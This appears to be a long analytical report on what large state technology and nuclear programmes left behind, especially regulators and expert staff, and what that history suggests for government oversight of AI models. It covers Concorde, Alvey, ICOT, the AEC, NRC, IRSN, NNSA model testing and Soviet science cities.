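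Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, judged ICOT more favourably as a way of organising research. They pointed out that Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, so a temporary institute of borrowed staff was an effective way to bring them together. They thought the project's most important effect was to spread the knowledge it created, and that pooling the companies' different strengths mattered less than in earlier consortia. They doubted that the project could be a model for others.

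Most of that knowledge left the public sector when the researchers did. In its first ten years, 184 researchers worked at ICOT, all under 35 and most on loan from companies. Ray thinks their experience may be one of the project's more significant benefits but could not tell when it would produce results. The budget comes to roughly 290 million yen per researcher. Training them cost less than that, because a substantial part of the money went on research contracts with the companies, but the project was still an expensive way to train people whom the state did not employ.

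Their skills would also have been poorly suited to evaluating today's frontier models. These are neural networks, which ICOT left out of its plan. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was right that parallel processing would be central to future computing, since every large AI model now depends on it. But experience with logic programming is little help in testing whether a neural network has a dangerous ability, which shows that absorptive capacity can be specific to one technology.

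MITI seems to have learned something, since its next ten-year computing programme planned to pursue several lines of research and choose between them at a halfway review. From 1985 MITI's information-technology agency, the IPA, also ran SIGMA, a 25-billion-yen project to automate software writing. Hardly anyone bought the resulting tools, and the company that MITI set up to sell them could not cover its costs. The IPA survived, and since 2024 it has housed Japan's AI Safety Institute. The agency existed before SIGMA, so it was not a product of the project, but because it was permanent, the government had somewhere to put a new task.

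### Alvey

Japan's announcement alarmed other governments, and about twenty of them started their own programmes. Britain's was the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1983 to 1988 and was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who led the committee that proposed it. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the government promised British industry "secure access to the new technology" and said its main aim was to produce goods and services that could compete in world markets.

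The promise of access was vague. Ostler (1990) asks in *The Alvey Programme* who would have lost access without the programme. Nobody had suggested that foreign suppliers would refuse to sell to British customers, and foreign employers were already hiring British researchers. Ostler concludes that British managers, shareholders and the government had the most to lose. If so, the stated sovereignty goal was mainly about who owned the industry, and the programme could be judged by whether British firms kept their independence.

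The government expected the research to cost £350 million over five years. It would pay for all £50 million of the university work and half of the £300 million of company work, about £200 million in total. The committee had wanted it to pay up to 90 percent of the cost of some company projects, which would have raised the total to £234 million. Ministers refused because they thought companies would take the work less seriously if they paid only a tenth of the cost.

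Unlike ICOT, Alvey had no central laboratory. It supported about 200 projects, typically three years long, in which companies and universities worked together from their own premises. The projects covered software engineering, very dense computer chips, how people interact with machines, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", the British name for AI programs that applied stored expertise. Partners had to agree who would own the results before they received any money, and these negotiations delayed many projects.

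Britain evaluated Alvey more thoroughly than most programmes of its time. A minister told Parliament in 1985 that the government had commissioned independent evaluations and would publish them (Hansard, 1985). Two university research groups, SPRU at Sussex and PREST at Manchester, did the work. *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) describes how they followed the programme while it was running. This method is useful for studying decisions, because people have not yet forgotten or revised their reasons, but it is a poor way to discover lasting effects. The National Audit Office's separate value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), appeared three months before the programme was due to end.

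The final report, Guy and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), found a broader research base and much closer contact between universities and industry. But the evaluators called the effect on competitiveness the programme's major disappointment. All the main indicators had worsened while it ran, British firms had lost market share, and several large ones had passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership. Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker, in 1990. Ray, one of the evaluators, attributes the weak exploitation of results to technical problems, poor links between companies' laboratories and factories, and joint projects that could not easily adapt when markets changed.

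The evaluators judged that research of this kind suits many purposes but cannot revive an industry without other measures, such as investors willing to wait and more attention to what users need. They did not call the research bad. Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey until 1987, agrees with their judgement in *Look Back in Alvey*. He lists a pool of highly skilled technologists among the programme's indirect benefits and concedes that few commercially successful products had followed. He had an interest in finding some benefits, but was also unusually ready to admit mistakes. One was a bulk order of untried computers from the British company GEC, which Ostler says the programme chose on purely patriotic grounds and which researchers disliked.

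Nobody planned to keep the Alvey programme's technologists in public service. Its small directorate drew its staff from industry and reported to a board of industrialists. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, found that the government departments lacked technical knowledge and that industry, which had it, dominated the directorate. The government was also reluctant to promise more skilled people. When members of the House of Lords asked whether it would fund the 780 extra graduates the Alvey committee had recommended, the minister said he would have to take advice.

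Public funding then fell sharply. Ostler, who worked in the successor directorate from 1988 to 1990, says the government cut 90 percent of the money for domestic collaboration. Ostler's other figures imply a smaller cut, from about £40 million a year under Alvey to less than £20 million a year in the next programme, though companies were slow to take up even that. The department also lost track of earlier plans. Oakley remembered the knowledge-based systems work as a ten-year plan, but Ostler, who was responsible for that field a few years later, found no trace of the idea.

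### The four results compared

| Programme | Sovereignty goal | Money and duration | Result against the goal | What stayed in public hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde | Lead in supersonic flight, keep the ability to design large aircraft | From 1962; a loss of £4.4 billion in 1975 prices when combined with Britain's reactors | Fourteen aircraft for airlines instead of 150, none sold abroad by choice | Experience of joint certification; state engineers, in a shrinking workforce |
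| Plan Calcul | A computer industry free of American control | Subsidies, loans and public orders, 1966 to 1975 | CII merged with an American-controlled firm | IRIA, now Inria, which helps to evaluate AI |
| Fifth Generation | World leadership in a new kind of computer | 54 billion yen, 1982 to 1992, then extensions | Prototypes, little commercial use | Little beyond published results; most researchers were on loan from companies |
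| Alvey | Competitive British firms with secure access to technology | £350 million planned, about £200 million of it public, 1983 to 1988 | Falling market shares and foreign takeovers | University researchers and contacts, then much less funding |

All four programmes failed to meet their industrial goals. Their engineers and researchers generally kept their skills and used them elsewhere, but few ended up where a regulator could call on them. Only one programme left a new public institute that still exists.

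IRIA may have survived partly because France founded it as a public body in its own right, whereas ICOT was a temporary laboratory and Alvey's directorate was an office in a ministry. Its subject may also have helped, because general research in computer science remained useful after CII's machines became obsolete. Or it may have had good leaders and sympathetic ministers. One survivor is too few to tell these explanations apart. All of them suggest that a government that wants a lasting capacity should put it in an institution that does not depend on the success of the national product.

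The cases are also mixed on whether sponsors avoid bad news about their own projects. British ministers kept damaging advice about Concorde from the Cabinet in 1970. Two decades later, the British government published an evaluation of Alvey that found it had missed its main goal. The government may have been more willing to publish because Alvey was cheaper than Concorde, employed fewer people and had already finished. Commissioning the evaluators early probably also helped, because the government had promised to publish the results before it knew they were disappointing.

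### Selection, hindsight and the missing comparison

These four programmes are famous partly because they disappointed people. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *They Meant Well* sets out to describe six government projects that went wrong, including Concorde. Anyone who studies only cases chosen this way will conclude that state programmes fail.

The pattern of industrial failure in the table depends on the choice of cases, and would disappear if two earlier Japanese computer programmes replaced Concorde and Alvey. Between 1972 and 1976 MITI gave Japan's computer makers 70 billion yen, which they had to match, to build machines that could compete with IBM's. Ray reports that the new machines equalled the performance of IBM's range at prices 15 to 20 percent lower. A second project, on very dense chips, cost 72 billion yen between 1976 and 1980, of which the government paid 30 billion, and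 by 1980 Japanese firms led the world in the field. Both programmes met their industrial goals, with the same ministry and many of the same companies as the Fifth Generation. Ray attributes this to clear technical targets that suited every company's business plans.

The four cases are also not independent. Alvey was a response to the Fifth Generation and borrowed its faith in collaboration, so their failures partly overlap. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that the Japanese project's main effect abroad was to change how European governments organised research, by making joint work between companies and universities normal. Treleaven wrote this for an assessment of the project, which may have encouraged a generous judgement. If the claim is right, though, the project's largest legacy was outside Japan, where a national account of costs and benefits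 would miss it.

Hindsight also affects the verdicts. An article in *Nature* in 1992 faulted ICOT for ignoring two more promising approaches, neural networks and the massively parallel computers of the American company Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994, but neural networks now dominate AI. A critic in 1995 might have called the article half wrong, while a critic today would probably stress that it was right about neural networks. Concorde's reputation may also owe something to repetition within government. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, on the blog Soft Machines, suggests that Henderson's article lies at the root of the Treasury's lasting fear of large projects, but officials who repeat a view they already share add no evidence for it.

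British computer firms lost market share during Alvey, but they were losing ground before it began and might have declined faster without it. Conversely, Daniel Okimoto, a scholar of Japanese industry whom Ray quotes, thought that Japanese companies would probably have made their advances in chips without the government, only later. Some of Alvey's technologists would also have trained in computing without the programme. Concorde's engineers might have been just as productive elsewhere, since other employers quickly took on many of the skilled workers from the TSR-2 military aircraft after Britain cancelled it in 1965.

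The near absence of new inspectorates is also weak evidence about AI. Three of the four programmes produced computers that hardly anyone thought dangerous, so the public had little reason to demand inspections. Concorde could kill people, but Britain and France already had authorities to certify aircraft. A fairer test of whether building a technology leads a state to oversee it would use one that was both new and plainly dangerous.

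## Case histories of nuclear programmes that produced regulators

Nuclear energy was new and plainly dangerous, and governments developed it first. The United States, Britain and France all ran reactors to make plutonium for bombs before their utilities sold nuclear electricity. All three later gave reactor inspection to a separate body, and in at least two of them the inspectors' expertise came directly from the agency that had built the reactors. The separation was slow, taking twenty years in the United States after it first let private companies build reactors, and about forty in France after its atomic agency first set up a safety group.

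### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors, and told the AEC to continue making weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), the regulator's own historian, explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that officials hurried to develop civilian nuclear power less because of any shortage of electricity than because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead and damage American prestige. Civilian nuclear power was therefore partly a prestige programme, although one commissioner insisted that the race was "no Everest-climbing, kudos-providing contest", because other countries would side with the winner.

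The AEC did build regulatory capacity. Soon after 1954 it formed a regulatory staff, who wrote rules on radiation exposure, the handling of nuclear material and the qualifications of reactor operators. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. A panel of part-time outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application separately from the staff. But the commissioners made the final decision, and they were also under pressure to make the industry grow.

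The two duties came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only in confidence. It then voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

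After this dispute the Joint Committee asked its staff whether to split the AEC. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Congress instead passed more limited reforms in 1957. It wrote the advisory committee into law, made the AEC publish the committee's reports on licence applications, and required public hearings. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because the same bill contained the accident insurance that the industry wanted.

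Regulatory staff remained scarce. Between 1965 and 1970 utilities ordered many more and much larger reactors. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, which implies nearly five times as many cases per person. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than eighteen months, and the utilities complained bitterly about the delay.

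The regulators also lacked a research budget. They most needed to know whether a large reactor's emergency cooling would work if a main pipe broke, because in large reactors a molten core might escape from the containment building. Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to test this. According to a history published by Idaho National Laboratory, the regulatory staff had no independent control of research money, so the AEC never met their requests for results. Walker adds that the AEC moved money from this work to the fast breeder, which it regarded as a national priority.

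In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho finally ran preliminary tests. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that existing plants were unsafe. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, partly because its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

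The news got out, and the AEC had to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days. Ford and Kendall (1974), who wrote for the campaign group that supplied the citizens' organisations with their technical case, point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. But some of the doubts came from scientists at the AEC's laboratories. Two other laboratory scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued in 1969 that the AEC's radiation limits could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most radiation specialists thought this greatly overstated the risk, yet in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted releases from power plants about a hundredfold. The programme had trained some of its best-informed critics, and they had an effect while still working for its sponsor.

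The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was abolished without an accident prompting it. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Critics compared the AEC, which did both, to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon, after the Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that could license plants faster.

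Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the licensing and regulatory staff, the boards that heard licensing cases, and as many research staff as the White House budget director thought it needed to check safety claims. The AEC's regulations stayed in force. Nearly everything else went to an energy research agency, including what a Senate report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library calls the AEC's "extensive technical staff and national laboratories".

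The NRC had no laboratories, so Congress gave it a research office of its own and required other federal agencies to help. The energy research agency had to do research for the NRC at cost, and to give it information and physical access to facilities so that it could acquire expertise. The NRC could therefore set research questions for the laboratories that had developed the reactors. Engineers in Idaho had begun RELAP, a computer program for simulating loss-of-coolant accidents, under the AEC, and the NRC went on to pay for it. The long-delayed experimental reactor in Idaho ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in 1978.

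The NRC had narrow authority over the government's own nuclear facilities. It could license the research agency's new demonstration reactors and its storage sites for highly radioactive waste, but not its weapons plants.

Creating the NRC as a separate regulator did not guarantee its independence. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for fundamental changes, above all in the NRC's attitudes. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the new agency, and that regulators and industry treated compliance with complicated rules as equivalent to safety. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned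 that operators might wrongly shut off the emergency cooling, but nobody had sent them new instructions.

The NRC had a clear legal mandate and expert staff, but it still had Tran's conversion problem. Walker notes that similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power. The NRC changed its rules on operator training, set up an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site.

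*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, based on a two-year investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving in to the industry for nearly twenty years by letting serious safety problems get worse. POGO campaigns against close ties between regulators and industry, and Walker worked for the NRC, so neither is neutral. But they agree that the agency was slow to act on problems it knew about.

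### Windscale and the British inspectorate

Britain's first large reactors were two air-cooled piles at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, which made plutonium for bombs. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit to the Harwell research laboratory, worked out what would happen if a pile caught fire and radioactive air went up the chimney. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the chairman of the design committee told him, "Two tons of air go up chimney every second. Can't filter that." Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, later returned from the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then construction of the chimneys was well under way, so the builders had to put the filters at the top.

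One of the Windscale piles caught fire in October 1957. The filters held back much of the radioactive material, but the government still had to ban the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. William Penney, who directed the Aldermaston weapons laboratory, led the first inquiry. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the full report, partly because he feared it would hurt his chances of renewing nuclear cooperation with the United States.

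A second inquiry, under Sir Alexander Fleck, led to a licensing act in 1959, and the new inspectorate started work in the Ministry of Power in 1960. Officials had proposed an independent inspectorate before the fire, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* notes, but the fire made them act sooner.

The act gave the inspectors no authority over Windscale, where the fire happened, or over the other sites of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that had built the piles, according to Laurence Williams, a later chief inspector whose account appears in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The website History of Occupational Safety and Health lists the Authority's sites at Harwell and Dounreay among the inspectorate's original responsibilities, but Williams was in a better position to know. The inspectors spent the 1960s on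 commercial power stations. They gained authority over fuel plants in 1970, over work on nuclear submarines in the naval dockyards in 1987, and over the Atomic Energy Authority in the 1990s. The weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield came last, in 1997, forty years after the fire.

The first inspectors must have come, directly or indirectly, from the organisations they inspected or from those organisations' suppliers. In 1960 nearly everyone in Britain with reactor experience had gained it at the Atomic Energy Authority or at the companies building the first power stations, and many of those companies' engineers had trained at the Authority's reactor school at Harwell. This is an inference from the labour market, because published accounts of the inspectorate concentrate on its legal powers.

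The inspectorate was not independent of ministers who wanted nuclear power. The National Archives' *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors* traces its moves from the Ministry of Power to the Ministry of Technology, which also ran the Concorde programme, and then to the departments of trade and energy. It did not join the Health and Safety Executive, a general workplace regulator, until 1975, and then reluctantly.

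In the early 1970s the nuclear inspectorate stopped construction of a new power station at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the design of its boilers. The redesign took nearly eighteen months and cost the state-owned electricity generator a great deal of money. The generator responded by asking for safety reviews before construction started, which suited both sides. The inspectorate belonged to a sponsoring ministry at the time, so the case counts against the simple view that a regulator in that position will favour the industry. Its legal power to stop work seems to have mattered more than which ministry it belonged to.

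British inspectors also adapted to a technology that their country had not developed. Their experience was with gas-cooled reactors, but in the 1980s the government wanted to build an American water-cooled design at Sizewell in Suffolk. The inspectorate reviewed the design in detail and published the principles by which it would judge any new station. The public inquiry into Sizewell then required the inspectors to explain how they made decisions, which Williams said had improved their methods considerably. Training on one kind of reactor evidently gave them enough knowledge to judge another.

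### France's experts and their two separations

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, set up a small group of engineers to examine reactor safety between 1958 and 1960. One of its leading members, Jean Bourgeois, had been in charge of Zoé, the first French reactor. In 1976 he became the first director of IPSN, a new safety institute within the CEA. The Ministry of Industry had its own small safety service, which made the decisions and relied on IPSN for technical advice.

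For a quarter of a century, the IPSN experts who advised the French state on reactor safety worked for the CEA, the organisation that had introduced reactors to France. This conflict of interest was slightly weaker because from the 1970s the state electricity company built reactors of an American type, so the experts were mostly judging other people's work. However, the CEA owned part of Framatome, which made these reactors.

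After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, the French government's radiation protection service played down the fallout over France, and many people concluded that officials had lied to them. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, writes in its history that the accident strengthened the idea of a more open regulator, more independent of industry. But IPSN's experts did not leave the CEA until sixteen years after the accident. In a mission letter of the late 1990s, reproduced on the official website Vie publique, the government asked how these specialists could support the public authorities without interference. By then IPSN was calling separation from the CEA necessary, and it complained in its annual report that the reform had taken longer than planned.

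Parliament created IRSN in May 2001, and the government completed the separation with the *Décret relatif à l'Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire* (Journal officiel, 2002). IRSN combined IPSN with the radiation protection office. According to France Science's *IRSN*, it brought together more than 1,500 experts and researchers and answered to the ministers for defence, the environment, industry, research and health. In 2006 the ministry's safety service also became independent, as ASN. ASN now made the decisions and IRSN advised it, and neither belonged to the builder.

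This arrangement lasted less than twenty years. In February 2023 the government proposed to merge IRSN into ASN. The National Assembly rejected the merger that spring, but Parliament passed a new bill in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

The merger's supporters argued that France would soon have to assess at least six new reactors while deciding how long its old ones could run. They thought having two bodies work on the same files wasted time and scarce specialists, and that a single body would recruit more easily and communicate more clearly in an emergency. They could also point to the NRC, which has long employed its own technical reviewers and made its own licensing decisions.

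IRSN's unions, many scientists and opposition members of Parliament replied that keeping the experts separate from the regulator had worked well. IRSN published its advice, so anyone could see when ASN departed from it and ask why. They feared that managers of a merged body might settle such disagreements before the public heard of them. They also thought it reckless to reorganise the experts just when the workload was about to rise, because some would leave. As a compromise, Parliament required the merged body, ASNR, to distinguish expert assessment from decision-making in its internal rules.

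The critics' point about visible disagreement is stronger on principle, and the American record supports it. In 1956 the governor of Michigan had to ask for a report that the AEC would not release, and Congress had to pass a law to make such reports public. But the merger joined two bodies that were already independent of the CEA, so it did not bring back the conflict of interest that existed before 2002. ASNR has existed for less than two years, which is too short to judge whether it has lost experts or become less frank.

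### What happened before separation

In outline, a state agency that built reactors trained people who understood them, an accident or scandal discredited the arrangement, and a law then moved some of those people into a separate regulator. A regulator could be set up only once there were trained people to staff it. American legislators considered a separate regulator in the 1950s but dropped the idea, largely because they did not expect to find the staff.

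Accidents were less essential. Windscale brought forward a reform that officials already had in mind, and the accident that influenced France, Chernobyl, happened abroad. The United States had no such accident to prompt it, and separated its regulator from its nuclear programme after years of smaller disputes, four years before its worst nuclear accident.

Before regulation was separated from promotion, the sponsoring agencies behaved much as the theory of sponsor bias predicts. They withheld unwelcome reports and moved safety money to favourite projects. The damage was limited because they also employed people willing to object, and some of those people had somewhere to take their objections. In the United States they often went to Congress, whose atomic energy committee had its own staff and a legal right to information. In Britain, Macmillan faced no comparable body in 1957.

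Governments were also much slower to let inspectors into their own military sites than into power stations. Britain waited until 1997, and the United States never gave the NRC general authority over its weapons plants. Secrecy explains only part of this, because some inspectors in both countries could have obtained clearance.

The three cases cannot show how often states that build nuclear technology become good regulators, because all three succeeded to some degree. By contrast, the Soviet Union built a large nuclear industry but created a dedicated safety inspectorate for it only in 1983, three years before Chernobyl. India designed and built many of its own reactors, but for decades its regulator reported to a commission whose chairman ran the department that operated those reactors.

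A country did not have to build reactors to inspect them. Finland bought its power reactors from the Soviet Union and Sweden, and insisted that the Soviet ones have a Western-style containment building, which the original design lacked. Its regulator has a good reputation abroad. Finland could oversee the technology without building it partly because larger countries had published their research, much of which came from large state programmes. It could also draw on suppliers who needed its business.

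### The weapons laboratories and AI models

When the AEC was split, the American weapons laboratories passed to the energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia still design and maintain nuclear weapons under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Since 2024 the NNSA and the national laboratories have also helped to examine AI models.

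AI companies need the government to test fully whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear bomb. A tester has to know which of the model's answers are correct and which are dangerous. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a company cannot just compile an answer sheet. OpenAI acknowledged in its December 2024 safety report on the o1 model that it had used no classified information in its nuclear tests and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

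In April 2024 Anthropic began letting NNSA specialists test its Claude models in a top-secret computing environment, where they could ask questions that the company's own staff could not lawfully formulate. In August 2025 it announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The classifier should flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how reactors work. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic could use outside the classified setting, and Anthropic wrote artificial conversations to test the classifier. The company reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and began using the classifier on real traffic.

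Artificial conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, particularly if a determined user disguises the purpose of a question. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different objection in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if Anthropic had never trained the model on sensitive nuclear information, a reassuring result might show only that the model lacked the information, not that the testers had probed it thoroughly. Outsiders cannot check this because the questions and results are secret.

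The Department of Commerce has tried to make this expertise available more widely. In November 2024 its AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of AISI, set up a taskforce to test models for national security risks, whose members included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. Like the NRC in 1975, the institute had no weapons experts or secure laboratories of its own and relied on those that other agencies already paid for.

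This is a strong example of AI oversight drawing on old public capacity. That capacity would not have existed without the nuclear programme, and no company could have bought it elsewhere. But it is narrow, because a physicist who can recognise a dangerous answer about a warhead has no special insight into cyberattacks or into whether a model deceives its users.

The weapons programme also left large costs. According to its chief historian, Eric Boyle, the U.S. Department of Energy has spent more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years on the legacy of nuclear weapons, including maintaining the stockpile and cleaning up old sites (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). Because weapons work never stopped, the laboratories never needed another reason to keep their experts. A country that closed its weapons programme would probably lose this expertise within a generation. Private contractors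 run the laboratories for the government, so the scientists are not quite public employees, but the department decides what they work on.

The laboratories have become customers of the companies whose models they help to test. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientific work, and in July 2025 Livermore made Claude available to about 10,000 staff. Nobody has shown that this made any test less strict, but the AEC's history is a reason to keep the people who test the models separate from those who depend on the models.

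### How far the analogy goes

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began with extensive control over the nuclear industry. The government owned the nuclear fuel and lent it to the utilities, and no plant could load it without a licence. Engineers had learned most of what they knew about reactor safety in government laboratories. When a company claimed that its cooling system would work, the government could test a model of it at its test site in Idaho.

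Private companies hold most frontier models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. They can buy or rent their own chips, and in most countries they need no licence to train a model. A government that wants skilled inspectors usually has to hire them from industry, whereas the AEC's regulators could recruit inside their own agency. Outside its nuclear laboratories, the state has few secrets that would help it judge a model, while developers hold the training data and internal test results it would need.

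The difference in ownership is smaller after 1963, when General Electric and Westinghouse started to sell large reactors commercially. Regulators then faced private manufacturers who understood the newest designs better than they did, and applications arrived faster than staff could review them. AI evaluators are in a similar position. But reactors took years to build, which gave the AEC time to ask for changes, and they could not be copied. AI companies release new models every few months, and anyone can download the open-weight ones.

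The British precedent fits a sovereign AI programme better than private development, because the state would own the computers and the model, as it once owned the reactors at Windscale. It suggests that such a government would accept inspection of commercial models first and its own military models last. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

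## Statistical studies of what large public research programmes leave behind

The nuclear programmes in the United States, Britain and France all ended with working regulators, so their histories cannot show how much the programmes contributed. Economists address this problem by comparing the places or firms a programme reached with similar ones it did not reach. They use the second group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the first group without the programme, and the estimate is less reliable the less alike the groups are.

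### Soviet science cities and their matched towns

From the 1930s the Soviet government developed 95 middle-sized towns in what is now Russia as centres of mostly military research. It built about a third of them from scratch and moved scientists in from elsewhere in the country. After the Soviet Union dissolved, direct government spending on research fell by about 75 percent as a share of GDP, and half of Russia's researchers lost their jobs. In the 2000s the state resumed support for only 14 of the towns. The others are an unusually good test of what remains after state funding ends. Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2020) studied them twenty years later in *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*.

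A simple comparison would flatter the programme. In 2010, 22.4 percent of people in an average science city had a university degree, against 11.0 percent in other municipalities. But Soviet planners had favoured warmer and more urban districts, many of them near Moscow, where people might have been better educated anyway. Schweiger and colleagues therefore looked for a twin for each science city:

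1. They assigned the cities to present-day municipalities, which are roughly the size of American counties. They left out four cities whose location is still unclear and four Siberian regional capitals where the research district was only a suburb. That left 84 municipalities.
2. They collected facts about every Russian municipality that could have influenced both the planners' choice and the town's later prosperity. These included climate, distance from a railway in 1943, defence plants in 1947 and universities in 1959. They also used the urban population in 1897, 1926, 1939 and 1959, so that a fast-growing town would get a fast-growing twin.
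3. They required twins to agree exactly on four points: whether the state had closed the town to outsiders, whether it was mountainous, and whether it had fresh water and a research institute. The twin of a closed science city was typically a closed town with a military base.
4. From the remaining candidates they chose the one with the smallest overall distance from the science city. This distance combines the differences on all the other characteristics. It puts them on a common scale, so that population in thousands does not swamp temperature in degrees.
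5. They subtracted each twin's result from the science city's result and averaged the differences.

The procedure matched 79 of the 84 municipalities to similar ordinary towns, using some of those towns more than once. Matching reduced the gap in university degrees from 11 percentage points to about 4.5. About 60 percent of the original gap therefore reflected the kind of place the planners chose, and the rest is the estimated effect of the programme.

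The published version, *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022), reaches the same general conclusion that science cities are more innovative and productive and have more highly skilled workers. In a summary for CEPR, a European network of economists, they put the pay advantage at about $250 a month in skilled jobs and $100 to $120 in less skilled ones. Leaving out the 14 towns that regained state support hardly changes most of these advantages, including the more educated population, but it considerably shrinks those in patents and research jobs. In the 2020 draft, an average science city had about eight more European patent applications than its twin over ten years, and about three more once those 14 towns were left out.

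### What could bias the comparison

The most serious threat to the comparison is that planners may have picked towns with some promising quality that the data do not record, which would make the twins poorer matches than they look. Schweiger and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because a few officials chose the sites in secret, with little expert advice, and cared mainly about secrecy and ease of control. When they asked the historian Mark Harrison how the officials chose within those limits, he guessed that it was like a blindfolded child pinning the tail on a donkey.

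They also calculated how strong a hidden advantage would have to be to overturn each result. In the draft, it would have to raise a town's odds of selection about fourfold to explain away the gap in university degrees, but only by about 35 percent to explain away the higher productivity of small firms, so the productivity result is much less secure.

Twins are often close neighbours, so a science city may have affected its own twin. The comparison understates the effect if the science city made its twin richer, and overstates it if the science city drew graduates away. The method also cannot show whether Russia as a whole gained, because a programme that only moved scientists from one place to another would still produce a gap between the towns.

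Some of the most relevant places are missing because five closed cities had no suitable twin. The five include Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, where Soviet reactors made plutonium for weapons. Russia's statistical office does not publish job and wage figures for closed cities, so comparisons on those measures rest on fewer towns.

The advantage may also be fading. The gap in university degrees was about 5.4 percentage points among people born in 1965 or earlier and 3.2 among younger people, a drop of two-fifths. But Schweiger and colleagues stress that the younger gap is still clearly positive and that satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, show no catching up.

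### Moon contractors and wartime clusters

The American moon programme poses a similar problem, because NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at the work. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to separate the effect of the money from the firms' existing strengths. From the reports they listed the technologies a space programme needed, independently of NASA's choices. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to find which industries in which counties had a head start.

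They used manufacturing data for large urban counties from 1947 to 1992 to compare the growth of these industries before and after the space race with that of other industries over the same years. If one of these industries grew by 60 percent and a comparable one by 20 percent, the programme's estimated effect would be 40 percentage points. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before the space race, which makes the comparison more credible.

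Employment and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 percent. But Kantor and Whalley said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and that firms became bigger without becoming more productive. A dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives as typical for government spending in general.

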